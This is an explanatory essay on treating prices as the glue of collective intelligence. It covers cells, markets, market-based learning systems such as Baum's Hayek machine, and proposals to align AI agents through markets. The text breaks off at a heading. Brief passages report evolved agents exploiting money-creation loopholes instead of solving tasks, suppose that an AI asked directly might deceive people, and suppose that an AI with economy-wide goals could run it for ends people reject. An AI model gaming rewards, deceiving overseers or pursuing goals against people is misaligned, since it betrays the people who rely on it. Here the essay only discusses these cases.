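People who depend entirely on themselves can plan for little beyond food and shelter. Someone who can rely on billions of others can spend years preparing to become a sports announcer. Lyons and colleagues see the same division of labour in the body, where a cell can specialise because other cells do the rest, and they argue that the whole acquires goals that none of its parts has. Lyons's essay *Strong intelligence* compares the economy's response to a supply shock with a person's signature, which looks much the same whatever pen and paper they use. The body adapts as it writes, without first working out a full description of the task.

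Lyons argues that the economy is a single intelligence because the people in it share a model. He regards prices as a model of the economy because they track relative scarcity, and everyone can see the same prices. He then draws on active inference, a theory that explains an organism's behaviour through its internal model of what it expects to sense. He reasons that if having a self goes with having such a model, then everyone who shares a model belongs to the same self.

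But people can see the same price and disagree about nearly everything else. As Levin remarks in the discussion after the talk, a sale may happen because the buyer and the seller have different views of what the thing is worth. Tissues raise a different difficulty, because a voltage pattern can guide growth only if it varies from place to place. A uniform voltage could not mark where the head should go. The pattern is therefore more like land prices across a city than the single price of pencils. Lyons similarly suggests that economic geography, which studies why finance gathers in New York and technology in San Francisco, might help explain why the heart and kidneys form where they do.

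*Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* supports the idea of a unified whole with a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow studied rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He showed that, under some mild conditions, the only rule that always gives a consistent result is to follow one person's ranking, whatever everyone else wants. The paper describes the virtual governor as a "dictator" of this kind, spread across the whole system. But Arrow's dictator is one of the individuals, and in a market more than one person's wishes affect the outcome. A result by Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu is evidence against a unified whole. Rational consumers can together produce patterns of demand that no single rational consumer would, so a market can coordinate people without acting on one consistent set of preferences.

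### What the glue and its parts need

Near the end of the talk, Lyons lists what he thinks any cognitive glue must have:

- It gathers all the relevant information and condenses it into one shared set of mathematically useful objects, such as numbers.
- These objects influence the subagents, so that changing the objects changes what the subagents do.
- New information spreads through the system quickly and accurately.
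- Some process, such as competition, keeps the subagents honest.
- The result is an accurate and rational shared model of relative scarcities.

Lyons calls prices "accurate" when relative prices match relative scarcities, and "rational" when nobody can predict which way a price will move next. If traders knew that tin would cost more next week, they would buy it now, and the price would rise today. Speculators earn money by correcting such errors.

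It is hard to see how the electric face could meet this last standard. A body plan depends on the same pattern appearing in each tadpole, so someone who has studied earlier tadpoles can predict it. Some prices are predictable too. Fresh strawberries, for example, are cheap in summer because nobody can store them until winter. But a defender of the theory would still need to identify what plays the role of speculators in a tissue, or drop the requirement for cells.

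The condition about honesty is also open to question. Lyons illustrates it with a pencil seller who raises prices without cause and loses customers to rivals. In Thoughtforms Life's *Economics, deep learning, and basal cognition*, the AI researcher David Bloomin told Lyons that communication has to be useful to both sides, but not necessarily honest. Two agents may discover which signals are worth sending without a mechanism to enforce the truth. Lyons replied that by honesty he meant conveying one's plans clearly, as drivers do when they signal a turn.

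Lyons requires only that the parts can rank their options. Economists call an agent rational if its preferences are complete (it can compare any two options) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C). Lyons thinks such an ordering exists almost everywhere in nature. Levin asked whether a part would also need some memory of the alternatives. Lyons replied by citing the neuroscientist Paul Cisek, who has proposed that the brain prepares several movements at once, which compete until one is selected. Lyons suspects that cells do something similar, but says he does not know.

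The results for random traders partly support Lyons, since those programs achieved nearly all the possible gains without ranking anything. *More Thumbs Than Rules* draws a similar lesson, that market institutions can do most of the cognitive work for traders of minimal intelligence. But the programs could pay and never traded at a loss, and a preference ordering guarantees neither of these. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees has a complete and transitive ordering if temperatures closer to 20 count as better, but it cannot give up some of one thing to get more of another.

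### Shapes, genes and budgets

Unlike an axolotl's limb, which stops growing when it is complete, an economy has no finished shape. Lyons and colleagues concede this and answer with the concept of allostasis, which physiologists define as stability through change. The body, for example, raises its blood pressure for exercise and lowers it for sleep. They argue that an economy likewise stays stable by changing its set points as supply and demand change, and that prices correspond to the signals that carry information about the body's state to the brain. Lyons says in the talk that, rather than really trying to make pencils, the economy in principle has allostasis as its only goal.

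This answer makes the theory harder to test. With a fixed target, an experimenter can cut a limb at a new place and say beforehand what will grow back. If the set points move whenever conditions do, almost any outcome could be counted as the new set point. The theory would have to predict where the set points will move or identify something that stays constant while they do. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* offers the requirement that purchases match sales, which it lists beside the target shape of an organism. But a target shape specifies where each part goes, while this requirement is the same whether an economy makes millions of pencils or none. Prices also don't always return to equilibrium after a disturbance, as Scarf's example shows.

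Another difference is that the cells of a body share nearly all their genes, while traders are mostly strangers. A liver cell has no descendants outside the body, so it gains little in evolutionary terms by cheating the other cells. Bloomin argues that two agents with exactly the same goals are one agent that has to learn to pass messages to itself. By that reasoning, cells have Hayek's knowledge problem but hardly any incentive problem, and a price would be a more complicated solution than they need.

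Lyons and colleagues reply that cells do not cooperate by nature and may compete with one another. They also cite evidence that blocking communication through gap junctions can promote tumours without a prior genetic change, which shows that shared genes are not always enough to keep cells working together. But the evidence doesn't establish whether the blocked signals had given cells an incentive to cooperate or had only directed their behaviour. The signals would be much like prices only if they provided an incentive.

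The most serious gap in the analogy is that cells, as the theory describes them, have no budget. Bloomin gives the example of a narrow road that cannot take every car at once. Even if the drivers all signal their plans perfectly, that does not settle who waits. A toll would, because drivers with less urgent journeys would stay away. Budgets also discourage exaggeration, since someone who overstates their need for bread pays for loaves they do not want. In the three-cell circuit, no cell gives up anything in return for its effect on the others.

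Energy could conceivably play this part, since cells compete for resources, and biologists could look for signs of it. Each of the robot's three programs valued its last unit of capacity at 4 because they all faced the same price. Similarly, if cells shared out sugar and oxygen as though both had prices, every cell in the tissue could give up about the same amount of sugar for slightly more oxygen and be no worse off. That amount would rise throughout the tissue if oxygen became scarcer. Finding this pattern would be much better evidence than a matching equation, because batteries have no such trade-off between two goods.

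### Levin's blind test

In the discussion after the talk, Levin proposed "a weird Turing test" for the theory. Economists would receive data from a system of many parts, without knowing what it was, and say whether it looked like an economy. Lyons would first explain what economic data normally look like, such as prices over time or records of purchases and sales. Levin could then supply data in that form from, for example, cells communicating as an embryo forms its main axis. He also suggested mixing the biological data with output from a simple business game, such as one about a lemonade stand, with the graphics removed. Lyons liked the idea but expected most economists to be cautious about drawing conclusions.

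Levin immediately saw that the test would be flawed if anything can look like an economy. It would therefore also need data from other systems, such as electrical circuits or the weather. Assuming that the economists recognise real markets, three results would be especially informative.

| Cell data | Circuits and weather | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Judged economic | Judged not economic | Cells share something with markets that the other systems lack |
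| Judged not economic | Judged not economic | The tissue does not behave recognisably like an economy |
| Judged economic | Judged economic | The likeness is too easy to find to mean much |

The second result would count directly against Lyons and Levin. Their claim covers every cognitive glue, so one clear exception would refute it, provided that the tissue really solves problems collectively and the economists were not reacting to some quirk of the format. The third would not refute the claim but would show that it has almost no content. The first would support the claim for only one kind of tissue, and even then the economists should have to say which variable is the price. Biologists could then raise that variable and check whether cells use less of whatever it is supposed to be the price of.

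Levin also proposed a test of learning. He and his colleagues had studied models of gene networks, in which each gene switches others on or off according to fixed equations. The genes had no memory and the connections never changed, but some networks still showed six kinds of learning, including the conditioning that Pavlov found in dogs. Levin conjectures that a simulated economy could learn in the same way even if its traders could not. The robot's programs could not pass this test, because when the person stops talking, the price falls back from 5 to 4, the old shares return, and nothing in the system records that anyone spoke. Memory would require, for example, several equilibria or stocks of goods that take time to run down.

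Lyons agreed to look into the blind test. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor*, which appeared in July 2026, reports no results from one. It also leaves for future research how to predict a virtual governor's preferences from the interactions that produce it. Lyons discusses the theory with Marcus Shera, an expert on Hayek's Austrian school of economics, in Wong's podcast episode *Price as the Cognitive Glue of Multiple Intelligences*. RePEc, a database of economics research, lists only one work that cites Lyons and Levin's preprint, a paper by Michael Timothy Bennett on whether biological systems are more intelligent than artificial ones, which it lists in two versions.

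## The case for building a mind as a market

A programmer can give every part of an artificial mind a budget, though nobody has shown that cells have them. Several researchers have built such systems to find out whether simple agents that pay one another can solve problems none of them could solve alone.

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea that a mind has many parts back to Plato, who compared the mind to a political state. The paper opens with a question from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence: "What kinds of smaller entities cooperate inside your mind to do your work?" In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky answered that they are agents, each too simple to count as intelligent. But something has to decide which agent acts at each moment. If a head agent that understood the whole situation made that decision,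 it would already be the mind the theory was meant to explain.

Learning in such a society raises the problem of credit assignment, which Minsky described in 1961. Winning a game of chess may involve a million decisions, and giving each of them a millionth of the credit would reward the blunders along with the good moves. Miller and Drexler reported in *Markets and Computation* (1988) that Minsky thought the learning programs of the day still had this problem. A market offers a way to choose which agent acts and to assign credit. The agents bid for the right to act, and their payments to each other divide up the reward.

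### The bucket brigade

The computer scientist John Holland built learning programs called classifier systems from many if-then rules. QuantEcon's *Genetic Algorithms and Classifier Systems* calls this design a "brain as a competitive economy". In Holland's payment scheme, the bucket brigade, rules bid to act on the current state of a problem, and the winner pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it.

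Suppose three agents act in turn to solve a puzzle. They bid 2, 5 and 9, and solving the puzzle earns the last one 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5, from the second agent | 3 |
| Second | 5 | 9, from the third agent | 4 |
| Third | 9 | 10, from solving the puzzle | 1 |

The gains add up to 8, which is the reward of 10 minus the 2 that the first agent paid for the starting position. The first agent profited without any information about how the puzzle would end. It only had to leave the puzzle in a state that the second agent would pay more than 2 for.

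These bids are unlikely to last. The second agent pays 5 for a position that brings it 9, so a rival with the same skill could bid 6 and still make money. An agent that paid 11 for that position would lose 2 each time and eventually run out of money. Competition therefore pushes each bid toward the amount the agent then receives. If every agent moves its bid halfway toward what it just received, the bids become 3.5, 7 and 9.5 after one run and 5.25, 8.25 and 9.75 after two. All three approach 10. If the last step worked only half the time and the agents adjusted their bids slightly after each run, the bids would end up near 5, the expected reward.

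Temporal-difference learning, a standard way for a program to learn from rewards, works much like the bucket brigade. The program estimates how much future reward each situation will bring. After each step, it moves its estimate for the previous situation toward the reward it just received plus its estimate for the new situation. In the bucket brigade, the next agent's bid replaces the estimate for the new situation. Richard Sutton proved in 1988 that temporal-difference estimates converge under certain conditions, but Chang and colleagues point out that his proof doesn't account for competition between agents. An agent that pays its own bid prefers to win with a low bid, and it can do so when no rival would bid nearly as much.

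Long chains are also difficult because each run passes the reward back to only one more agent. If all three bids had started at zero, the third agent would have earned something on the first run, the second agent on the second run and the first agent only on the third. In a chain of 100 agents, the first would earn nothing until the 100th run. Grefenstette (1988) studied how to assign credit when long sequences of rules act before a reward in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) write in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that classifier systems rarely produced stable chains of more than a few agents.

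### Agoric systems

Miller and Drexler wanted to use markets to run whole computer systems. They called such systems "agoric", after the Greek word for a marketplace. In an agoric system, pieces of software called objects buy and sell storage, processor time and services. Programmers already prevented one object from reading or altering another's contents, so that a mistake in one part of a program would not corrupt the rest. Miller and Drexler regarded this protection as a kind of property right and proposed extending it to the machine's resources. Some operating systems, for example, gave every running process an equal turn on the processor, so a process could get more computing done at the expense of the others by creating more processes. It would gain nothing by doing this if it had to buy its time.

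Objects would also pay rent for memory, and the system would evict any object that nobody was willing to pay for. A program that often needs the same result could then use the price of memory to decide whether to store it or recalculate it each time. Storing it makes sense if the rent is lower than the total cost of recalculating it. If memory became more expensive, programs would delete the stored results that save them the least.

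Miller and Drexler give an example in which prices do better than a list of priorities. An urgent theorem-proving program and a less urgent simulation of flowing liquid both run faster on the first of two machines. The theorem prover gains only a little, but the simulation gains far more because that machine has special hardware. A scheduler that ranked programs by urgency would give the first machine to the theorem prover. In a market, the simulation would bid heavily for the first machine and offer almost nothing for the second. The second machine would then be so cheap that the theorem prover might choose it instead.

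Miller and Drexler did not want prices everywhere, however. The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets coordinate people so well, and part of the answer is that bargaining and bookkeeping have costs. For very small transactions, these costs exceed any benefit, so the two expected small objects to group into firms under central direction. This also helped explain why nobody had yet built a full agoric system, since most programs were still small enough to work without one. Interest returned with blockchains. Marginal Revolution's *Hayek in the Machine* (2019) quotes a group of researchers who thought the Ethereum network provided the beginnings of an agoric system.

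Miller and Drexler also argued that a market can be intelligent. For example, no individual could match what the computer industry has achieved. But they thought an agoric system, like human society, would typically have no goals as a whole, and they proposed to measure its intelligence by how well it achieves the goals that individuals set for it. This is a weaker claim than Lyons and Levin's, and the design of agoric systems doesn't depend on the stronger one.

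### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum used some of Miller and Drexler's principles to build a learning program, which he named the Hayek machine in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996). He and Igor Durdanovic later developed a more powerful version. The program starts with random code and learns only from the rewards it receives for solving problems.

The agents in the later version are short programs, each with its own money. They act through a series of auctions:

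1. Each agent simulates what its program would do to the current state of the problem and estimates the value of the result. It bids this estimate, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction.
3. The new winner carries out its actions and keeps any reward they earn. It now owns the problem and will receive the winning bid in the next auction.

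The current owner can bid too. If it wins again, it pays itself, so it never has to sell for less than the value it assigns to the problem.

When an agent has more than ten times a fixed starting sum, it creates a mutated copy of itself and gives the copy that sum. In return, the copy pays its creator a tenth of its profits and a small constant amount. All agents pay a tiny tax on each instruction they execute, which discourages slow programs. If an agent's money falls below its starting sum, the machine deletes the agent and returns any remaining money to its creator. The first agents have no money. A hand-written program generates them from random code until one happens to earn a reward.

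Baum based the design on two rules. Everything that matters to the result must belong to some agent, and money must be conserved, so whatever one agent pays, another receives. If agents also trade only when they profit, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the whole group earns from the world.

Suppose competition has raised every bid in the chain of three agents to 10. A newcomer that can also earn 10 from the last position would have to bid more than 10 to win it, and would lose money. A newcomer that can earn 12 could bid 11, pay that to the agent before it, and keep 1. Profit therefore shows whether a new agent improves the system, even if nobody has worked out how the rest of the system functions. This is the main attraction of building a mind as a market, because it lets evolution improve a complicated program one small part at a time.

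### Breaking the rules

Long chains of agents break down if money is lost along the way. Suppose a tenth of every payment disappeared. In a chain of 100 agents, the last would still earn 10 from the world, but the first would receive only about 0.0003, which would hardly cover its costs, even if every agent bid all it expected to receive. Baum and Durdanovic normally taxed agents a millionth of a unit per instruction. When they raised the tax too far, the economy collapsed into a collection of essentially random agents.

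Creating money is just as harmful. If every payment grew by a tenth on its way to the seller, two agents could get rich by selling the same unsolved problem back and forth. Extra money entered some of Baum and Durdanovic's runs through programming errors, or because they gave new agents outside funds. The agents learned to exploit it and stopped cooperating on the problems. In *Compuchemical Economies*, Somers (2010) quotes Baum's warning that an evolutionary program "will always discover any loophole to earn money more simply".

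Baum and Durdanovic also ran their machine without secure ownership. They chose the winner of each auction at random, with better odds for higher bids, as one designer of classifier systems had recommended. An agent that had brought a problem close to a solution might then have to sell it to a low bidder. Under this rule the machine never solved a problem with more than six blocks, while the normal version could handle a hundred or more. Since nothing else about the machine had changed, this is good evidence that secure ownership was essential to the design.

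Holland's classifier systems broke the ownership rule in another way. Many agents were active at once and usually shared the reward. An agent could therefore profit by being active when the reward arrived, even if its own action made the result worse.

### Blocks, cubes and cars

The block problems come from Blocks World, a standard test for planning programs. In Baum and Durdanovic's version, one stack of coloured blocks is the template, and three other stacks contain the same set of colours, randomly arranged. The program must copy the template onto one of those three stacks, moving only one block at a time from the top of a stack, and then declare that it has finished. It receives no reward until then. With 200 blocks in three colours there are about 10⁹⁵ possible templates, so the program must find a general method.

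Some runs included a built-in function that counted how many blocks, starting from the bottom, already matched the template.

| Method | With the counting function | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek machine | Almost all 100-block templates, and nearly 90 percent of 200-block templates in the best run | About 50 blocks |
| Neural network with temporal-difference learning | About 8 blocks | 4 blocks |

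The neural network had an easier task because it did not have to recognise when it had finished. Baum and Durdanovic also tested genetic programming, which evolves whole programs by mutating and recombining them. It used the same programming language as the Hayek machine, but its best run solved only 70 percent of three-block problems and 30 percent of four-block problems.

The trained machine contained a thousand or more agents, which had divided up the work. Some cleared wrong blocks from the stack. Most of the others added blocks, each by a different sequence of moves, and a few declared the problem finished. Their bids rose with the number of correct blocks, so the agent that could make the most progress usually won the auction. On the largest problems, hundreds of agents acted one after another before any reward arrived. Training took about a week on a personal computer of the time,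 but afterwards the machine solved new 200-block problems in a few seconds.

The counting function was a big hint because it gave the agents a ready-made measure of progress. But the neural network did far worse with the same hint, and the Hayek machine still reached about 50 blocks after evolving its own rough version of the function. The results are therefore good evidence that this economy could assign credit along very long chains.

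Rubik's cube was harder. In one set-up, the machine practised on lightly scrambled cubes and then harder ones, again with a function that measured its progress. After a few days it could solve 80 percent of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40 percent of those scrambled with 30. In another, it started with thoroughly scrambled cubes and learned to place about ten of the small pieces, completing the first layer and part of the second. Every version stopped improving after a few days.

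Baum and Durdanovic also tried Rush Hour, a commercial puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded six-by-six grid to let a marked car out. The set has 40 puzzles. The best run learned to solve nine of them, and all the runs together solved 15. Genetic programming with the same instructions could solve only simplified versions with some cars removed. The Hayek machine solved puzzle 20 in five auctions:

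| Auction | Winning agent | Paid | Received | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
| 2 | A1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
| 3 | A1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| 4 | A1198 | 13.74 | 13.85 | 0.11 |
| 5 | A1198 | 13.85 | 13.00 | −0.85 |

The bids rose as the marked car got closer to the exit. The last agent won twice in a row and so paid itself 13.85 in the fifth auction. Overall, it paid 13.74 for a position that earned it 13, a loss of 0.74. It made up for this with profits on other puzzles.

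This line of work stalled because an auction can choose only among agents that already exist. The Hayek machine produced new agents largely by random mutation. As a Rubik's cube nears completion, making progress without undoing earlier work takes longer and longer sequences of moves, and the chance that mutation will find such a sequence falls exponentially. Baum and Durdanovic tried to improve the search by rewarding agents for creating other useful agents. These creators did 30 to 50 percent better than a control that replaced the agents they created with random mutants. But they used so much computing time that the machine performed no better than the simpler version. Gradient training, which calculates how to adjust all the weights of a neural network together, later gave researchers a much more efficient way to search.

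### Bidding what an action is worth

Chang and colleagues returned to the problem with agents whose bids came from neural networks. They also switched to a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In Holland's and Baum's auctions, the winner pays its own bid, so it has a reason to bid less than the position is worth.

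Suppose acting is worth 9 to an agent, and its best rival bids 7. With any bid above 7, the agent wins and pays 7, which leaves a gain of 2. If the agent bid 6, it would lose the auction and the gain. Bidding 12 instead of 9 would change the result only if the rival bid between 9 and 12, and the agent would then pay more than acting is worth. The agent therefore does best to bid 9, whatever the others bid.

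In a society of agents, the value of an agent acting is the total reward the society can expect if that agent acts now and the best agents act afterwards. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the optimal Q-value. If every agent bids its own optimal Q-value, the auction always selects the right agent. Baum had noticed this informally, and Chang and colleagues proved it.

The agents do not know these values at the start, so they learn them much as in the bucket brigade. Each agent treats the value of acting as its immediate reward plus the highest bid in the next auction, usually with a small discount for the delay. Because this value depends on other agents' later bids, honest bidding is no longer the best choice regardless of what the others do. It is still a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain by changing its own bid while the others keep theirs.

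The second-price rule can also create money. If the top two bids are 100 and 5, the new winner pays only 5, but the previous winner receives 100. Earlier agents may then learn to aim for a position worth only 10. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble, and it breaks Baum's rule that money is conserved. They prevent it by including at least two copies of every agent. At the honest equilibrium, the copies bid the same amount, so the winner pays exactly what the previous winner receives.

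Copies also add competition. Suppose there are only two agents, and acting is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the wrong agent wins. Neither has a reason to change its bid, because the first pays nothing and the second would have to pay 100 to win. Adding copies makes it riskier to bid too much. But the proof shows only that honest bidding is an equilibrium, not that agents will learn to reach it.

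Chang and colleagues tested this in a corridor of six positions, with a reward of 0.8 at the far end. Societies without copies failed to learn the best route. In some, bids fell almost to zero. In another, which did not conserve money, the agent that moved away from the reward outbid the one that moved toward it. The society that learned fastest had copies and passed on exactly the second-highest bid as payment.

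In a larger test, the agents were ready-made skills for opening a door and walking to one of two goals. When the researchers moved the reward from one goal to the other, the society adapted faster than a single network that chose among the same skills, and the society's weights changed less. Chang and colleagues suspect that learning from separate trades leaves the useful parts of the society intact, but they describe the evidence as only suggestive. Because they supplied the skills, the experiment didn't test whether a market can discover them.

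Agents built on language models now start with many skills. *Economy of Minds* (2026) applies bucket-brigade payments to such agents, and *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) uses auctions to divide research and mathematics tasks among them.

### Beliefs as prices

A market inside a mind could also determine what the mind believes. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use a market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. People already have beliefs about such statements, including the twin prime conjecture that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by exactly 2. When Yitang Zhang proved a weaker result about the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and his colleagues were tempted to become more confident of the conjecture, but they had no rule for how much more.

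Standard probability theory cannot describe this kind of uncertainty, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of any statement that implies it. A mathematical truth holds in all circumstances, so it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, whereas a real reasoner has to calculate the digit first.

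Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a share in each statement, worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. A separate program slowly proves theorems, and traders respond to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell. Each trader must be a reasonably fast program, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

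A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. This condition alone has many consequences, one of which is that prices must eventually settle. If the price of a share swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, an efficient trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 and sell it at 60, earning 20 cents each time and never risking more than the price of one share.

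The same reasoning shows that a logical inductor can recognise patterns before it sees the proofs. Suppose a fast program produces an endless list of statements that are all theorems, though their proofs are very long. If new statements on the list kept selling for well under $1, a trader could profit by buying them and waiting for the proofs. Their prices must therefore approach $1, perhaps long before the proofs arrive. If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper, lists twelve properties that a good reasoner should have. The researchers built in only two (a computer can calculate the probabilities, and efficient traders cannot exploit them) and proved that the other ten follow.

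The main theorem is that logical inductors exist, and its proof shows how to build one. One program adds more traders each day from a list of all efficient traders. It limits how much each can lose and gives less weight to those further down the list, so that their combined possible losses stay finite. A second program, the market maker, takes their combined orders and finds prices at which the traders together can gain at most a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because the rules require orders to change gradually as prices change. The daily gains shrink quickly enough that their total stays limited.

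These prices come close to meeting Lyons's standard of rationality, under which nobody can predict which way a price will move next. Over time, a logical inductor's average forecast of its own future probabilities comes to match its present ones. But its prices measure how likely statements are to be true rather than how scarce anything is. A central market maker also sets them after inspecting every order, so the design does not show that traders could find the prices on their own.

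The theorem guarantees good beliefs only in the long run, and no program can calculate how long that will take. If a program could calculate a date by which the price of any given theorem would settle near $1, people could use those dates to find out whether any statement was provable, and logicians have shown that no program can do this for every statement. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", partly because it uses computing resources inefficiently. It also provides no way to choose what to think about next, so it leaves open which part of a mind should act.

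## Proposals to align and govern AI agents through markets

The agents in Baum's Hayek machine solved puzzles inside a single program, so they could harm only one another. AI agents that shop, negotiate and write software for different owners can also harm people who never agreed to deal with them. Lyons and colleagues want to prevent this by connecting AI systems to the signals that already coordinate people, such as prices. A group at Google DeepMind proposes building separate, supervised markets for AI agents.

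### Misalignment as an externality

Researchers usually describe AI alignment as the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Lyons and colleagues instead want the things that happen to people to be things those people choose. They treat misalignment as a problem of externalities, because externalities fall on people who did not choose them. But they also argue that economists have never properly defined an externality, because economists assume that people are rational, and externalities could not exist under that assumption.

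In the paper's example, Alice's loud parties are worth $10 to her and cost her neighbour Bob $20 in lost sleep. If both are rational, Bob pays Alice something between those figures to stop. At $15, each ends up $5 better off. If the parties are instead worth $20 to Alice and cost Bob only $10, paying her to stop would cost him more than the noise does, so he puts up with it. Any noise Bob still suffers is therefore noise he chose to accept rather than pay to stop.

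Coase published the best-known version of this argument in 1960. Many economists conclude from it that externalities survive because bargaining is costly. Lyons and colleagues, following the economist Carl Dahlman, reply that the cost of bargaining is a cost like any other. If paying Alice, buying earplugs and moving house would each cost Bob more than quiet is worth to him, he rationally lives with the noise. The same logic implies that Bob "chooses" everything that would cost him too much to change, including the orbit of Mars.

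In *Machine economies*, Hartwich, Rieger and colleagues (2023) used Coase's argument to identify the conditions for efficient trade between machines, which include perfect information, rationality and low transaction costs. They concluded that human involvement makes these conditions harder to meet. Machines trading among themselves could come closer to meeting them, but it is unclear how they would enforce the rules.

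Bargaining also leaves open who should pay. If the law gave Bob a right to quiet, Alice's $10 parties would stop without any payment, and Bob would be $15 richer than if he had to buy her off. This matters for AI because people who paid an AI system to stop harming them would have removed the externality, but few of them would call the system aligned.

### Cognitive light cones and cancer

To avoid the conclusion that Bob chooses everything, Lyons and colleagues look for a boundary beyond which an agent no longer makes meaningful choices. They use Levin's concept of a cognitive light cone, the size of the largest goal an agent can actively pursue. This size can be measured in space, time or another dimension, such as the number of moves a chess program plans ahead. A single cell's light cone is tiny, while the cells of a regrowing limb collectively have one the size of the limb.

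An externality is then an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its cognitive light cone. Carbon monoxide is an externality for a household without a detector, because nobody there can notice it and respond. A storm may not be one for someone with insurance, who has already arranged to deal with the damage.

The paper models this kind of failure on cancer. On Levin's account, electrical signals in a healthy body help cells detect when a structure is complete and growth should stop. Cells that lose their connection to this signalling network return to the goals of their single-celled ancestors, mostly to feed, move and multiply, and treat the rest of the body as surroundings to exploit. Lyons and colleagues say such cells are no more selfish than healthy ones but "just have smaller selves". Similarly, a factory that pays nothing for its pollution produces too much because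 it has no price signal to stop. The remedy in both cases is to restore the connection, which for the factory could mean a tax.

The paper cites experiments in which researchers prevented or reversed tumours by changing the electrical state of cells. These results are evidence that electrical signals help control growth, but not that the signals work like prices. The paper also acknowledges that cancer-promoting genes can cause the disconnection and that cancer cells sometimes cooperate with each other.

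A more basic problem with the comparison is that the paper defines an externality as lying outside the light cone of the agent it affects, but in cancer the light cone of the cell causing the harm shrinks. Widening the light cone of whoever causes the harm does not always stop it. A factory's managers may know exactly what their smoke does to the town and still burn coal because it is profitable. An AI system whose goals covered the whole economy might likewise run it for purposes that people reject.

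### Shared signals instead of matching values

Lyons and colleagues conclude that alignment depends on whether a shared signal carries the effects of each agent's actions to the others, as prices do in an economy and electrical signals do in a body, rather than on how well the values of people and AI systems match. They therefore consider it meaningless to call an agent aligned in isolation. They also regard misalignment as reciprocal. If Alice's parties bother her neighbour Bob, stopping them imposes his wishes on her, so either neighbour could count as the cause of the conflict. In their view, the practical question is whether it would be cheaper to change the AI system or the human institutions around it.

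The robot with three programs shows how a signal can change behaviour without changing values. Suppose vision's work again does harm worth 3 per unit, but to people outside the robot rather than to the other programs. At the original price of 4, the programs produce a total value of 76, but vision's 6 units do harm worth 18, which leaves a net value of 58. The table shows what happens if vision is charged extra for each unit.

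| Extra charge on vision | Price to all three | Vision, planning, speech | Value to programs | Harm to outsiders | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6, 4, 2 | 76 | 18 | 58 |
| 3 | 3 | 4, 5, 3 | 73 | 12 | 61 |
| 6 | 2 | 2, 6, 4 | 64 | 6 | 58 |
| 9 | 1 | 0, 7, 5 | 49 | 0 | 49 |

A charge of 3 raises the net value to 61, the highest possible. Vision still values a further unit at 10 − x and has no concern for outsiders. It uses less only because each unit costs more. To that extent, the example supports the claim that agents can act compatibly without sharing values.

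But somebody had to measure the harm and set the charge at 3. A charge of 6 cancels the whole gain, and a charge of 9 is worse than none. Smaller errors matter less. A charge of 1.5 still achieves three quarters of the possible gain, raising the net value to 60.25. A rough estimate would therefore be good enough for harms that people can measure, such as heat or smoke. The harm an AI system does by misleading voters or weakening people's skills is much harder to quantify. Comparing 3 units of harm to outsiders with 3 units of benefit to the programs also requires a judgement about whose interests count and how much. The size of the charge therefore depends on values, even though Lyons and colleagues hope to treat alignment mainly as an engineering problem rather than a philosophical one.

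### The alignment compiler

Lyons and colleagues would like people to specify an outcome and let a market determine how to reach it, rather than set each charge by hand. They call this idea an alignment compiler, after the anatomical compiler, a technology that Levin hopes will translate a desired body shape into the signals that would make cells build it.

The compiler is modeled on Scott Sumner's proposal for steering a central bank. Suppose the bank wants nominal GDP, the total value of a country's output at current prices, to grow by 5 percent. It offers to buy or sell, at a fixed price of $5, a contract that will pay $1 for each percentage point of growth. Traders who expect 6 percent growth will buy, because they expect the contract to pay $6. Each purchase makes the bank tighten its policy slightly, which lowers expected growth. Traders who expect 4 percent will sell, and each sale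 makes the bank loosen its policy. Trading stops when the market expects growth of 5 percent. The bank doesn't need a detailed model of the economy, because it relies on the traders' knowledge.

In the alignment compiler, AI systems would be among the traders. People would in effect ask these systems what humans would have to do to align them. Trades in a contract would trigger changes in what people do until the contract's price settled at the desired level. Lyons and colleagues expect honest answers because markets reward traders for revealing what they believe, whereas an AI system asked directly might deceive people or make something up.

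Even the version for central banks has trouble rewarding traders. If a purchase made the bank correct its policy perfectly, growth would be 5 percent, the contract would pay exactly the $5 it cost, and the trader who noticed the problem would earn nothing. As in Grossman and Stiglitz's argument about research, traders have a reason to contribute information only if the market leaves part of the error uncorrected.

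### What the contract would pay on

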